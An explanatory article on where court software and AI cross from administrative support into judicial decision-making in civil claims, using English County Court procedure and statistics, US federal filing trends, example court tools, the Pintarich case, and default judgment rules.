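# Using AI to process backlogged civil claims in courts: where administrative support ends and judicial decision begins

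## How a civil claim is decided and why courts fall behind

A civil claim is a demand that one person or organisation makes against another through a court, most often for money. Courts in many countries receive more of these claims than they can deal with promptly. Some now use software, including artificial intelligence (AI), to sort files, group similar cases, enter judgments and draft rulings. Much of this is office work that does not need a judge, but some of it decides who owes what to whom, which in most legal systems is a judge's job. Both kinds of work occur in the same case, sometimes only days apart, and the boundary between them is not always obvious.

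England and Wales offer a clear example of the process because their County Court handles most ordinary civil disputes under one standard procedure, and the government publishes figures on it every quarter. The Ministry of Justice's *Guide to Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2025) lists debt first among the typical cases.

### One claim, from form to bailiff

Suppose a parking company says that a driver overstayed on private land and owes it £170. The company fills in a claim form, often as one of a large batch, and pays a fee. Court staff and their computer systems check the form, give it a number and issue it, which formally begins the claim. No judge looks at the form. A single processing office, the Civil National Business Centre, handled 99% of money claims in the last quarter of 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026).

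The driver then receives the claim form and a response pack, a step called service. She has 14 days to respond, or 28 if she first sends a short acknowledgment. She can pay, admit the debt and ask for time, dispute it, or do nothing. If she does nothing, the company can ask for a default judgment, which the court enters because she did not respond, without deciding whether she owed the money. Court staff can enter this judgment, and they can usually enter judgment on an admission too.

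If the defendant files a defence, a court officer proposes a track for the case and both sides fill in a questionnaire. A judge then allocates the claim to a track based on its value and complexity. The Ministry of Justice's *Civil courts* (2025) lists four tracks: small claims, fast, intermediate and multi-track. A £170 parking dispute goes to the small claims track, as did 67% of the money and damages claims that courts allocated in the last quarter of 2025. It will probably go through mediation first, since the courts are making that a standard step for claims of up to £10,000.

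If mediation fails, the court gives the parties directions, which are instructions about what evidence to send and by when. A judge can give these, but for some routine steps a legal adviser, a legally qualified member of the court's staff, can act instead. A party who objects to what the legal adviser decides can ask a judge to look at the matter afresh.

The case then goes to a hearing, normally before a district judge sitting alone. The driver may well have no lawyer. According to the Ministry of Justice, only the claimant had a lawyer in 41% of the claims defended in the last quarter of 2025, and only the defendant did in 3%. The judge rules, and the loser can seek permission to appeal.

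If the driver still does not pay after the company wins, the company has to return to court and choose a method of enforcement, such as a warrant that sends bailiffs to take goods, deductions from her wages, or a charge on her home. Court staff process much of this, and judges deal with the disputes. The company has six years from the date of the judgment to enforce it.

### What makes a decision judicial

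In a statement quoted in Legal Cheek's *New security office to protect judges outside court as threats rise* (2026), Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice and head of the judiciary of England and Wales, described the role of judges as "deciding cases independently, according to the law, and without fear or favour". Most lawyers would consider this description incomplete.

In the parking case, independence means that nobody, including the minister whose department pays for the building, can tell the district judge which way to rule. The judge has to hear both the driver and the company, and find out what happened (whether she could read the sign, and whether she was even the one driving) before deciding how the law applies. The judge then has to give reasons, even if they take only five minutes of speech at the end of the hearing. The loser can then understand why she lost, and a higher judge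 has something to examine, which is why a right of appeal is worth much less when the judge gives only a result.

Who performs a task is a poor guide to whether it is judicial in this sense. Judges spend part of their day choosing tracks and fixing dates. This is case management, which moves a claim along without deciding who is right. Staff enter default judgments, which have almost none of the features just described, yet bailiffs can enforce them just as they can a judgment after a trial.

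### The queue in England and Wales

The County Court received 571,250 claims in April to June 2026, the most since the ministry began publishing quarterly figures in 2009, according to Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026). The Law Gazette (2026) reported that defendants contested 82,000 claims in the same months and that 12,000 went to trial. The full-year waiting times for 2025 come from Legal Futures' *"We're making progress" says minister as county court delays fall* (2026).

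| | 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,938,000 | 571,250 |
| Claims defended | 279,000 (14% of claims) | 82,000 (14%) |
| Trials | 54,000 (3%) | 12,000 (2%) |
| Median wait for trial, small claims | 39.3 weeks | 41.0 weeks |
| Median wait for trial, other tracks | 60.7 weeks | 55.9 weeks |

The percentages are rough, since a trial in June usually belongs to a claim from the year before. They agree with the justice minister's estimate in *County Courts*, a written answer to Parliament, that about 3% of cases end at a final hearing (Sackman, 2026). Most of the rest settle or end in default judgment. The courts entered 368,000 judgments in April to June 2026, and 94% of them were default judgments, or roughly six for every ten new claims.

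Small debts account for much of the growth. Claims for less than £500 rose 21% in a year, to 245,000 in the quarter. The ministry thinks private parking charges are the likely reason for the rise in money claims.

In the same answer, Sackman told Parliament that her department holds no figure for the outstanding caseload. She argued that one would mislead, because parties drive the pace of civil cases and most never reach a final hearing. Other countries do count their pending civil cases: Spain had 2,772,757 at the end of June 2026, according to Europa Press' *C-LM registró una tasa de litigiosidad del 32,34 asuntos por cada 1.000* (2026), and Brazil has tens of millions. In England, "backlog" therefore mostly refers to waiting times, and the published times cover only the small minority of claims that reach trial.

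Those times have improved on the year before for the larger cases, but small claims have recently been taking longer. *County court delays continue to fall, figures show* (Legal Futures, 2026) reported a median for small claims of 36.1 weeks in the last quarter of 2025 and 37.6 in the first quarter of 2026. The median has since risen to 41 weeks. David Whitmore, who chairs the Consumer Legal Association, told Legal Futures that it was too early to say that the longer trend had reversed. That seems right, although two rises in a row are stronger evidence of a reversal than one. Average waits on all tracks are still about nine weeks longer than at the end of 2019.

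### The surge in US federal courts

Much of England's extra volume comes from organisations that file in bulk, while the recent growth in United States federal courts comes largely from people without lawyers. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) uses records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases from the fiscal years 2005 to 2026, excluding prisoners' cases and organised mass litigation. It also uses 46 million docket entries, which record the filings and orders in each case, from the 54 of 94 district courts that publish them in full.

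Self-represented litigants accounted for about 11% of these cases for roughly two decades, but 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. The number of their cases reached 41,490, up from an average of 23,210 a year before 2023, while filings by lawyers barely changed. The increase is concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where writing a coherent complaint is most of the work, and is nearly absent from patent and securities litigation. Almost all of it comes from plaintiffs.

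Looking only at finished cases can make courts seem faster than they are, because slow cases filed recently are still open. If half of all cases last six months and half last eighteen, the only finished cases among those filed in the past year will be six-month cases. Shah and Levy therefore measured the share of cases that ended within a fixed window, usually 180 days, and included only cases old enough to have had the full window. That share was hardly different for cases from 2023 to 2025 than for cases from 2015 to 2019. Windows of 90 and 365 days gave much the same result.

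The courts handled much more work while durations stayed stable, so the stable durations are not evidence of spare capacity. The number of cases nearly doubled and the completion rate stayed the same, which means judges and staff were closing over 4,000 cases a quarter within six months, up from roughly 2,000. Docket entries per self-represented case in the first 180 days also rose from 16.9 to 23.3, and the total per court was 158% above its earlier average by the second quarter of 2025. A slowdown in cases that run for several years would not be visible yet.

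Shah and Levy call their evidence descriptive and do not claim that AI is the cause, because chatbots reached everyone at once and left no comparison group. In their most direct test, they ran a commercial AI-text detector on 1,600 randomly chosen complaints, 200 for each year from 2019 to 2026, some written by lawyers and some not. The detector flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. From 2023 to 2026, the share flagged rose from 1% to 18%.

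*A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Georgetown Law, 2026), the main published criticism, argues that the paper neglects the economy. It says household debt has grown and people sued over unpaid bills cannot pay a lawyer. *Economic Pains Drive Up Financial Civil Cases In State Courts* (Karp, 2026) lends this some support, reporting a jump in money-related cases in state courts, which hear most American civil litigation. But debtors who get sued are defendants, and the number of self-represented defendants in the federal data fell slightly. The response makes a stronger point that more individuals may have to sue for themselves when federal agencies stop enforcing consumer and civil rights law. It also questions the detector's reliability because nobody had benchmarked it on legal text. The detector flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which partly answers that objection,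 and the filing counts do not depend on the detector.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), a separate analysis of about 2.8 million filings, reached almost the same main finding. The share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 11.33% before the release of ChatGPT to 16.94% after it, through a steepening trend rather than a sudden jump. The two studies measured outcomes differently. Shah and Levy found the overall mix of results broadly stable, with judges dismissing 63% of resolved self-represented cases, compared with 60% before. Cohen-Sasson compared complaints within two large categories and found that those with signs of AI drafting cited more law, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others.

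### Two kinds of queue

The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* (2026), drawing on a New York Times report, describes a case that shows where court time goes. After his marriage ended, Donald Sauve, a 69-year-old Minnesota man, filed a handwritten federal claim against his former wife, her lawyer and a state judge. The court dismissed it within a month for lack of jurisdiction. Three months later he returned with a typed complaint written with ChatGPT and Claude, plus 50 further filings. The court had to read, catalogue and docket every one before Judge Patrick J. Schiltz dismissed the case again in a 14-page ruling. Software could have catalogued the filings in moments, but the judge would still have had to decide the case.

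The English figures for spring 2026 show the same separation. Judgments, almost all of them by default, rose by 26% on the year before, while defences rose by 15% and trials fell by 10%. Trials can fall for good reasons, such as successful mediation, so the drop does not prove a shortage of judges. But courts can issue far more judgments while holding fewer trials, so a tool that speeds up judgments may do nothing to speed up trials. It could even lengthen the wait for trial. About one claim in seven is defended, so if faster processing attracted another 100,000 claims, about 14,000 more disputes would head towards a judge.

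Those contested cases have the long waits, and the number of judges changes slowly. In the US federal courts, only Congress can increase it. That makes the queue for a judge the tempting one to automate. Shah and Levy suggest, among other remedies, a new lower court that "triages the simplest cases mostly with AI". Triage could mean sorting those cases for a judge or disposing of them.

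## What "supporting initial determinations" can mean

Official descriptions of court software are often as vague as Shah and Levy's word "triages". A court might, for example, announce a system for "supporting initial determinations". This phrase, which is an illustration and not a quotation from any court's plan, could describe anything from a tool that copies names off a form to one that issues orders.

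"Determination", the plainest of the three words, means a ruling that settles all or part of a question of right or liability between the parties. A ruling that a customer owes £900 of a disputed bill is a determination, while scheduling the hearing is case management. Anyone who uses the word for what software does is therefore describing more than administrative work, perhaps without intending to.

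Calling a determination "initial" implies that something may follow, but leaves unclear whether the determination takes effect if nothing does. If a judge must confirm it first, a defendant who never opens her post owes nothing yet, but if it stands unless someone objects, she may owe the whole sum.

"Supporting" is the hardest word to define because it leaves open who forms the first view of the case. A clerk can support the judge by putting the contract at the top of the file or by writing "claimant should win" on the cover. The note may sway the judge through anchoring, the tendency of later judgments to stay close to a first answer.

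Official documents use similar language. In Australia, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) advises officials who want new legislation on automated decisions by government agencies. Its examples of automated tasks range from matching data to producing a "preliminary assessment for use by a decision maker", recommending a decision, and making one. A system that makes the decision needs express authority in legislation. The note contains no such requirement for a preliminary assessment, so a department has a reason to prefer that label.

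American courts have the same difficulty. In *AI Readiness for the State Courts 2025* (2025), the National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that advises courts, tells them to write software contracts that "prohibit adjudicative functions", but its checklist gives no test for recognising those functions. The DC Courts' *AI Strategic Planning Roadmap* (2025) starts with low-risk internal projects, such as sorting requests to the IT help desk, but allows for later ones "within judicial functions and chambers operations".

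According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, the Australian Senate passed a bill requiring a tool that classifies older people's care needs to "support, not replace" the judgment of human assessors. The responsible department had received 834 requests for internal review of decisions made with the tool. The senators wanted humans to be able to override it, and without that power "support" would mean very little. The lower house had yet to pass the bill.

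### One invoice, five systems

Suppose a carpenter fits eight shelves in a café and bills the owner £1,800. She refuses to pay, he sues, and she argues in her defence that the work was defective because two shelves came away from the wall. She attaches photographs, and he attaches the invoice and a text in which she thanked him for a lovely job. A judge would have to decide what standard of work the contract required, whether the shelves failed because he fixed them badly or because she overloaded them, and how much to take off the bill.

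The court could use software on this claim in five ways:

- **Data extraction.** The system copies the names, dates and amount into the court's database and checks that the forms are complete.
- **Sorting.** It assigns the claim to a track, either from the amount alone or from an estimate of how complicated the dispute is.
- **Recommendation.** It produces a note for the judge which recommends that the carpenter recover £1,350, on the grounds that the owner accepted the work but a quarter of the shelves failed.
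- **Draft order.** It turns the same reasoning into an order for £1,350 that needs only the judge's approval.
- **Automatic order.** It sends that order to both parties, and the order becomes binding after 14 days unless one of them objects.

A press release could describe all five as "supporting initial determinations". Four questions help to tell them apart. These questions are a working test for comparing cases and have no legal standing in any country.

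1. Does the output change anyone's legal position?
2. Does producing it require weighing evidence or interpreting law?
3. What happens if no human acts?
4. Does the reviewer study the file before seeing the output?

A party's legal position is what she owes, what she is entitled to, and which steps remain open to her. The question about evidence distinguishes between copying "£1,800" from an invoice and working out whether the carpenter earned it. The last question is about the quality of review. A judge who looks at the photographs before seeing the software's answer can notice that she disagrees with it. If she starts from the answer, she is more likely to check whether it seems reasonable, and many wrong answers seem reasonable.

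| System | Changes legal position? | Weighs evidence or interprets law? | If no human acts | Does the reviewer study the file first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | Rarely, unless a rejection makes a filing late | Hardly at all | The claim waits | Usually not, but checking is easy |
| Sorting | Sometimes | Not by amount; yes by complexity | The claim follows its assigned track | Usually not |
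| Recommendation | Not by itself | Yes | The claim waits | Only if the court holds the note back |
| Draft order | Once the judge approves it | Yes | The claim waits | Probably not, since the draft saves time by coming first |
| Automatic order | Yes, after 14 days | Yes | The order binds both parties | Nobody reviews it unless a party objects |

The recommendation and the draft order look almost identical in the table, and in law the judge decides in both cases, but a draft order makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. A judge who has only a recommendation must write an order whichever way she rules. If she has a draft, she can agree by signing it, but disagreeing takes an afternoon. If she approves forty drafts in an hour, she has spent about 90 seconds on the shelves claim, and for practical purposes the software set the figure of £1,350. The Court of Justice of the European Union took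 a comparable view of credit scores in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment. A low override rate, meaning that reviewers change few of the outputs, would not show whether the judge was paying attention, because it could result from either accurate drafts or careless approval.

Under the automatic order, the café owner has to dispute the bill again within 14 days or lose, even though she has already told the court that she disputes it. Some defendants will miss the second letter or assume that their defence still stands, and the court would count their silence as acceptance.

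### How sorting can settle a case

Putting an £1,800 claim on the small claims track only requires comparing two numbers. Suppose the court also uses software to pick out claims with no real defence, sends those an automatic order, and gives everyone else a hearing. The café owner's defence is one line long: "Shelves fell down, not paying." The software puts the claim in the no-defence group, so she loses the hearing where she would have produced her photographs, even though nobody has ruled on her complaint about the shelves.

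In that arrangement, the software's triage is itself a judicial decision, because it determines whether a defence has any substance, a question that judges answer by weighing evidence and applying law. Errors that keep a claim from a hearing are also hard to find. A judge will notice fairly quickly when a claim didn't need the hearing it was given, but when a claim is wrongly denied one, the only person likely to notice is the defendant, who may have no lawyer and may not know that another route existed.

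Errors of this kind can run mostly in one direction. *Use of Natural Language Processing (NLP) in Civil Case Management* (Hannaford-Agor and Okazaki, 2023) describes an earlier set of rules that used data from courts' own databases to sort American civil cases into streamlined, general and complex pathways. The rules put 74% of cases on the correct pathway, 22% on one that was too low and 4% on one that was too high, so most of the mistakes gave a case less attention from the court than it needed.

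Hannaford-Agor and Okazaki blame part of the problem on the databases, which lacked many of the details that make a case complex, so they tested whether software could extract those details directly from the parties' documents. The software was trained on more than 66,000 documents from two courts in Arizona and one in Florida, and legally trained staff checked its results on 224 cases. It got the first plaintiff's name right 99% of the time and identified counterclaims correctly in about 95% of cases. It was less accurate on the amount of damages (65.3%) and on case type (39.2%), which was among the most important items for choosing a pathway.

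Current language models would probably do much better on case type. A court would still have to decide which way it would rather err. Sending doubtful cases to a judge uses the judicial time that the software is supposed to save.

Sorting can also direct judges to cases that need their attention. The same project worked with the Cleveland Municipal Court on software to flag debt cases with missing or inconsistent paperwork, such as a defendant's address that differs between the contract and the proof of service. The flags add protection as long as judges keep checking the unflagged files as before. If judges come to rely on the flags and stop checking those files, no judge will see the problems the software misses.

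### A filing checker in Texas

Texas courts use software from Tyler Technologies to check whether electronic filings meet the minimum standards for acceptance. They bought it because clerks could not keep up with the volume. The software started with one type of case and was about 60% accurate before it was trained on the courts' own data. Its accuracy has since reached almost 95%, better than human performance, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Improving document processing with automation*.

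The software ran around the clock at first. On Monday mornings, staff found two and a half days' worth of approved filings waiting for review, and they told the court that they always felt behind. The court now runs the software only during business hours. More generally, software can produce work for reviewers faster than they can review it.

By the four questions, this is about as close to pure administrative support as a court tool gets. Checking whether a filing meets minimum standards doesn't require a view on who should win, and a staff member reviews the result. But the reviewer sees the software's answer first, and staff have spent less and less time on review as the results improved.

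The accuracy figure comes from the court system's own account, which gives no comparable figure for the clerks and does not separate filings wrongly accepted from filings wrongly rejected. At 95% accuracy, the software would get 500 of every 10,000 filings wrong. A clerk can correct a wrong acceptance later, but after a wrong rejection, someone could lose their claim if the court does not preserve the original filing date and the deadline for suing passes before they refile.

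### A debt screener in Pennsylvania

Lancaster County's tool also checks documents, but its consequences are larger. Since January 2022, the county's Court of Common Pleas has sent eligible credit card cases to a programme that offers debtors free credit counselling and a supervised meeting with the creditor, according to the court's *Consumer Credit Card Diversion Program*. The American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit that administers private dispute resolution, built software to help run the programme.

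The programme's coordinator uploads the complaint and its supporting documents and starts the check. A language model compares the documents with seven eligibility criteria and produces an analysis that cites the relevant pages, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Scaling Court Diversion Tools*. The system then fills in a template for the court's order. If a document is missing, the order lists what else the creditor needs to file, and the coordinator can run the check again when the document arrives.

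The form in the Lancaster County Court of Common Pleas' *Case Management Order* suspends the proceedings and bars any judgment, "by default or otherwise", until the court removes the case from the programme. A correct finding of eligibility therefore protects a debtor who might never have answered the claim. A mistaken finding of ineligibility could expose the same debtor to a default judgment for the full amount, while a mistaken finding of eligibility mostly delays the creditor.

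From January to August 2024, creditors filed 480 cases, of which 420 were eligible. The parties settled 128 of those, creditors withdrew 68, and 22 ended in dismissal or some other discharge. The remaining 202 went back to the ordinary docket. These results don't show how the software performs, because its developers first visited the court in August 2024, when the coordinator was still working from PDFs and spreadsheets.

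The National Center for State Courts' *AI software gives boost to diversion programs* describes the tool as helping staff "evaluate and triage cases". In terms of the five systems, it combines sorting with a draft order. In the American Arbitration Association's *Modernizing Court Operations*, Yogesh Chaudhari, who oversaw the development, says that the court's clear rules made it easy to have AI do the checking "rather than manual review of the documents". Nothing happens until the coordinator acts, which is a real safeguard, but the coordinator sees the analysis first, and that order favours the software's conclusions. Its citations make it quick to verify what the model found, but they are much less help in spotting a document that it overlooked.

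### An unread letter from the tax office

If a reviewer approves an output without reading it, there is some doubt about whether anyone has made a decision. The Federal Court of Australia considered a version of this problem in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The case concerned a tax office, so it does not govern how courts handle their own claims, but the reasoning on both sides also applies to courts.

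Joseph Pintarich had filed several years of tax returns late and owed about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. Ian Celantano, the officer handling the request, spoke to Pintarich by phone in December 2014. Celantano noted that Pintarich would pay the tax while the office considered the interest, but Pintarich recalled Celantano telling him that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with". Pintarich asked for that in writing to show his bank.

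Celantano keyed some details into a template for bulk letters. The system generated a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. He did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later told him the letter was a mistake, and in 2016 it cancelled only part of the interest. He went to court, arguing that the office had already used its power in 2014 to cancel the interest and could not undo that.

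All three appeal judges thought Pintarich's reading of the letter was the natural one, but he lost by two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to cancel interest requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward act that expresses it. Celantano had reached a conclusion about when Pintarich should pay the tax but not about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he had no authority to cancel so much. The letter therefore announced a decision that nobody had made. The majority accepted that this might seem unfair and might make official letters less reliable, but thought such a mix-up was "unlikely to arise very often".

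Justice Kerr, dissenting, was sceptical of that prediction, since agencies already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He would have judged the letter by whether sending it was within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would take it for a decision. Celantano had the authority to cancel the interest, had Pintarich's request before him, and meant to send a letter. Kerr compared him to an officer who dictates a letter, gets back the wrong text and signs it without checking. Nobody could safely rely on such a letter if the agency could disown it by pointing to what its officer had been thinking.

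Kerr's argument about reliance is stronger than the majority's. In this case, requiring a human mind to reach the conclusion released a government agency from a written assurance on which a taxpayer and his bank had acted, even though the requirement sounds like a protection against machines. The majority's rule also depends on evidence of what the decision-maker was thinking, which is rarely available. The court had that evidence here because Celantano testified.

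The dissent's view is harder to accept when the unread document goes against someone. Suppose a judge approves the draft order for £1,350 without opening the café owner's file. Kerr remarked that a court's order is a decision even if it does not express what the judge intended, so the owner would be bound unless she had it corrected or won an appeal. On the majority's approach, she might argue that there had been no decision. But the majority were interpreting a power to cancel tax interest, and they accepted that their general description of a decision might not fit every issue. She would also struggle to prove that the judge had not opened her file, because judges do not normally give evidence about how they reached a ruling.

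The appeal judges themselves suggested that Pintarich could argue that the letter was a binding contract, or that the tax office could not go back on a statement he had relied on. They then refused to let him add those arguments, because the tax office might have called different evidence had he raised them at trial. The High Court, Australia's highest, declined in October 2018 to hear a further appeal, as Campbell (2018) reported in *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*. A senior tax officer called the refusal to cancel the interest "a bad look", and a tax journal article, *'It is a bad look'*, took its title from the remark.

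Australia still has no general framework for automated decisions by federal agencies. The government consulted from November 2024 to January 2025, and in July 2026 it announced that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework, according to Pollock (2026), in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*. In the meantime, Parliament can avoid the problem in *Pintarich* one statute at a time. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel tells officials that a law authorising automated decisions must name, by position or title, a person ultimately responsible for them. The law typically treats the system's decisions as that person's own.

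Under such a law, the output counts as a decision whether or not anyone thought about it, and the agency cannot disown it as the tax office did in Pintarich. The law also makes clear who is responsible for a mistake, but that person will usually be a minister or department head who may never have seen the file.

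## Default judgments and payment orders: legal effect without a judge's assessment

In *Pintarich*, a letter about interest did not count as a decision because no official had thought it through, but a County Court judgment can bind a defendant with just as little thought behind it. Courts in several countries have routinely turned unexamined claims into enforceable orders since long before generative AI. England and Wales use default judgments, while Germany and Estonia use payment orders, which tell someone to pay an alleged debt unless they object. These procedures are the place to start when considering whether software will displace judges in civil cases, because no judge assesses most undefended debt claims even now.

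### From silence to judgment in England and Wales

The driver with the £170 parking charge has 14 days to respond, counted from the date the court treats the claim as served. Under the Ministry of Justice's practice direction for Money Claim Online, a court website for claims of less than £100,000, the court posts her the claim form and treats it as served on the fifth day after issue. If the court issues the claim on 2 March, it counts as served on 7 March and her time runs out on 21 March, even if she has been away and has not opened the envelope.

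The company can then ask for judgment if it meets the conditions in *Part 12 Default Judgment* of the Civil Procedure Rules, which govern civil cases in England and Wales. For a fixed sum of money, the company only has to file a request. A court officer enters the judgment, which has the same status as one obtained by formal application, according to *What is Default Judgment?*, a guide from the solicitors' firm Hall Ellis. Some claims, including any claim against a child, need an application.

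Before entering judgment, the court must be satisfied that the driver was served, that she has not responded and the deadline has passed, that she has not paid, and that she has not admitted the whole debt and asked for time to pay. A clerk or a fairly simple computer program can check all of this from the case record without considering whether she overstayed in the car park.

The judgment is for the amount claimed, less anything she has paid, plus costs. She has to pay immediately unless the company asked for a later date or for instalments. If a claimant does not specify an amount, the default judgment establishes only that the defendant is liable, and the court still has to decide how much the defendant owes.

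The file behind a default judgment can contain very little. Money Claim Online limits the details of a claim to 1,080 characters, including spaces, unless the claimant sends fuller details separately. A claimant who uses the online box does not have to attach the contract. After judgment, the claimant can usually get a warrant by submitting another online form and paying a fee, so a company can go from a new claim to enforcement by bailiffs with three online forms. According to Witan Solicitors' *What Happens After a Default Judgment is Issued?*, the judgment also goes on a public register and affects the debtor's credit rating.

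The Crown, which in practice usually means a government department, gets better treatment than other defendants. When a claimant requests default judgment against it, a judge has to consider the request and be satisfied that the claimant served the papers properly, whereas the driver has to rely on the court office. The rule-makers evidently thought it was worth a judge's time to check service when the government might have missed a letter.

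The courts also run a newer service, Online Civil Money Claims. Its pilot rules, the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 51R*, were due to expire in October 2025, though the service was still operating the following spring. Under these rules, if a defendant without a lawyer did not respond in time, the court "must" enter judgment when the claimant asked. If the court had received any response, on paper or online, the claim had to go to a judge instead. Every judgment had to state the name and official role of the person who made it, which gave the defendant someone to hold responsible but did not prove that this person had looked at the file.

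### Cancelling a default judgment

Under the Ministry of Justice's *Part 13*, the court must set aside (cancel) a default judgment if the conditions for entering it were not met, for example because the driver had already filed a defence, or if she had paid the whole claim before judgment. In any other case, the court may set the judgment aside if she has a real prospect of defending the claim successfully, or if there is some other good reason to let her defend it. She has to provide evidence, and the court must consider whether she applied promptly.

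She also has to explain why she didn't respond to the claim. Exall (2026), in *Setting aside judgment*, notes that the Court of Appeal has applied the *Denton* principles to these applications. Judges developed those principles for parties who miss court deadlines. The judge asks how serious the failure was and why it happened, then considers all the circumstances. A driver with a good argument about the parking sign can still lose if she ignored the claim for months.

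Suppose instead that the driver moved house and the claim form went to her old flat. English law generally allows a claimant to serve an individual at her last known address, so the judgment may have been properly entered even though she never saw the papers. She must then ask the court to use its discretion to cancel it, whereas a neighbour whose defence the court mislaid is entitled to have his judgment cancelled. This protects a company that followed the rules, but the driver has the harder application although she is no more to blame than the neighbour.

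A default judgment also means that she has to persuade a judge that she might not owe the charge, whereas in a defended case the company would have had to prove that she did.

Under Part 12, the test is whether a defence is on file when the court enters judgment, so a late defence filed before then will generally block it. MyLawyer's *There has been no reply to the claim form*, a guide for claimants, advises them to request judgment as soon as possible after the 14 days are over, because the defendant can still reply until they do. A late defence does not always prevent judgment, however. 3PB, a barristers' chambers, describes an appeal by a defendant who had filed late after the court refused him more time, and who argued that his defence still prevented a default judgment. He lost the appeal, in which the chambers' own barrister opposed him.

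### When the court has not recorded a defence

These rules depend on the court knowing what it has received. Suppose the driver posts a paper defence, which reaches the processing centre on Tuesday and waits to be recorded. On Wednesday the company requests judgment online. The case record does not yet show the defence, so every condition appears to be met. A court officer applies the rule correctly to the outdated record and enters judgment against someone who responded in time.

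An MP asked the government in March 2026 what prevents this. In *Judgements*, a written answer of 13 April, Sackman (2026) described several precautions. Staff prioritise paper defences and send back the requests for judgment that those defences block. Money Claim Online has a delay, of unstated length, to allow a check for paper responses. In Online Civil Money Claims, staff process paper responses when they arrive, and the system has a function for setting aside a judgment if a response and a request for judgment coincide. She said the court cannot prevent a default judgment if it has not received a defence, but urgent procedures exist for cancelling one if the court finds that it made an error.

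The rules of Money Claim Online give defendants a small margin. A defence that reaches the system before 4 p.m. counts as filed that day, while a request for judgment that arrives after 9 a.m. counts as filed the next working day. If both arrive at noon on Monday, the defence therefore counts as filed first. This helps defendants who respond online, because the system records their response immediately, but it does not help those whose paper defence nobody has opened.

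Sackman also said in her answer that in 2025, when the County Court issued more than 1.9 million claims, the courts service classified 342 complaints about civil claims as "documents or information went missing" and 222 as "my documents were not filed". It recorded 92 incidents of loss or theft of paper documents inside its premises and 31 outside. She acknowledged that other cases would have gone unrecorded.

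The two groups of complaints total 564, or about three for every 10,000 claims, but this figure is a poor measure of the risk. It combines complaints from claimants and defendants about documents of every kind, and it omits mistakes that people didn't notice or complain about. A better measure would be the number of default judgments that courts cancelled because a defence had already arrived, as a share of defences filed. A week later, Sackman was asked whether her department collects data on document handling errors or lost filings in the County Court. She replied that it does not hold this information centrally.

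The department had also made no specific assessment of how reliably the courts record and process what defendants send. The reason given in the April answer was that problems in the live service had been few and quickly resolved, and had not suggested a need for a wider assessment. This reasoning is weak because the department would learn about most failures from the defendants affected, and some of them will pay or ignore the judgment without finding out what went wrong.

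An unverified, anonymous post on the MoneySavingExpert forum, *euro car park dcb legal judgement received in default*, shows what such a failure could look like to a defendant. The writer describes a claim form dated 3 March 2025, an acknowledgment on 20 March and a defence emailed on 3 April, for which she or he got an automatic receipt. A default judgment then arrived by post. If the court issued the claim on the date on the form, the defence was due by 5 April and so was in time. Another user replied that the court would correct the mistake once it saw the receipt. It probably would, since it must set aside the judgment in that situation, but a defendant who sent her only copy by ordinary post would have no receipt to show.

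The government's remedy is more digital filing, and it has announced that it will invest over £50 million in digitalising the County Court. This makes sense for this error, because when defendants type their defence into the court's own system, the court records it almost as soon as it receives it, but it won't help the driver whose claim form went to her old flat.

### Court staff with judicial powers

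A member of court staff, rather than a judge, may correct one of these mistakes. English law lets court staff do some judicial work, and the Courts and Tribunals (Judiciary and Functions of Staff) Act 2018 made general provision for this. Under *Courts Act 2003, Section 67B*, which the 2018 Act inserted, court rules can give judicial functions to staff who have the required qualifications or experience. Each staff member also needs authorisation from the head of the judiciary, who can attach conditions to it and withdraw it at any time.

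Under *Part 6A Exercise of judicial functions by authorised persons*, these staff take directions only from the head of the judiciary or their nominee while exercising a judicial function. The Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts, cannot direct them. A legal adviser's employer can therefore set her working hours but cannot tell her how to decide an application.

Under *Courts Act 2003, Section 67A*, court staff cannot send anyone to prison, grant certain injunctions, or order people out of their home if they object. Rule-makers decide which of the remaining functions to delegate. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Courts and Tribunals (Judiciary and Functions of Staff) Act 2018 Explanatory Notes* (2018), whenever they delegate a function they must consider giving the parties a right to have a judge reconsider the decision, and if they decide against it they must explain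 why to the Lord Chancellor.

Under the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 2E*, legal advisers at the Civil National Business Centre make decisions on paper, without a hearing. They must be barristers, solicitors or chartered legal executives. Either party then has 14 days to ask a district judge to reconsider the decision, also on paper. An earlier scheme, in the Ministry's *Practice Direction 51Z*, allowed court officers to give standard directions in simpler claims, with the same 14 days to ask for a district judge.

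The list of what legal advisers may do allows them to set aside a default judgment that the court had no right to enter, which mostly means checking dates and documents. They generally cannot set one aside on the ground that the defendant has a real prospect of success, unless all the parties agree and the debt is still unpaid. An application that requires assessing the strength of a contested defence goes to a judge.

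### Whether software could work under the same rules

Online Civil Money Claims already used a computer to calculate repayment rates that a judge could replace. Suppose a decorator and his customer, neither with a lawyer, disagree about an £800 bill. She admits owing £600 and offers £20 a month. He accepts the £600 but wants £100 a month. Under the pilot rules, the court's computer used a published formula and the information they had given to work out what she could afford, perhaps £45 a month. If the decorator accepted that figure and requested judgment, the court had to order payment at that rate. Either of them then had 19 days to ask a judge to redetermine it.

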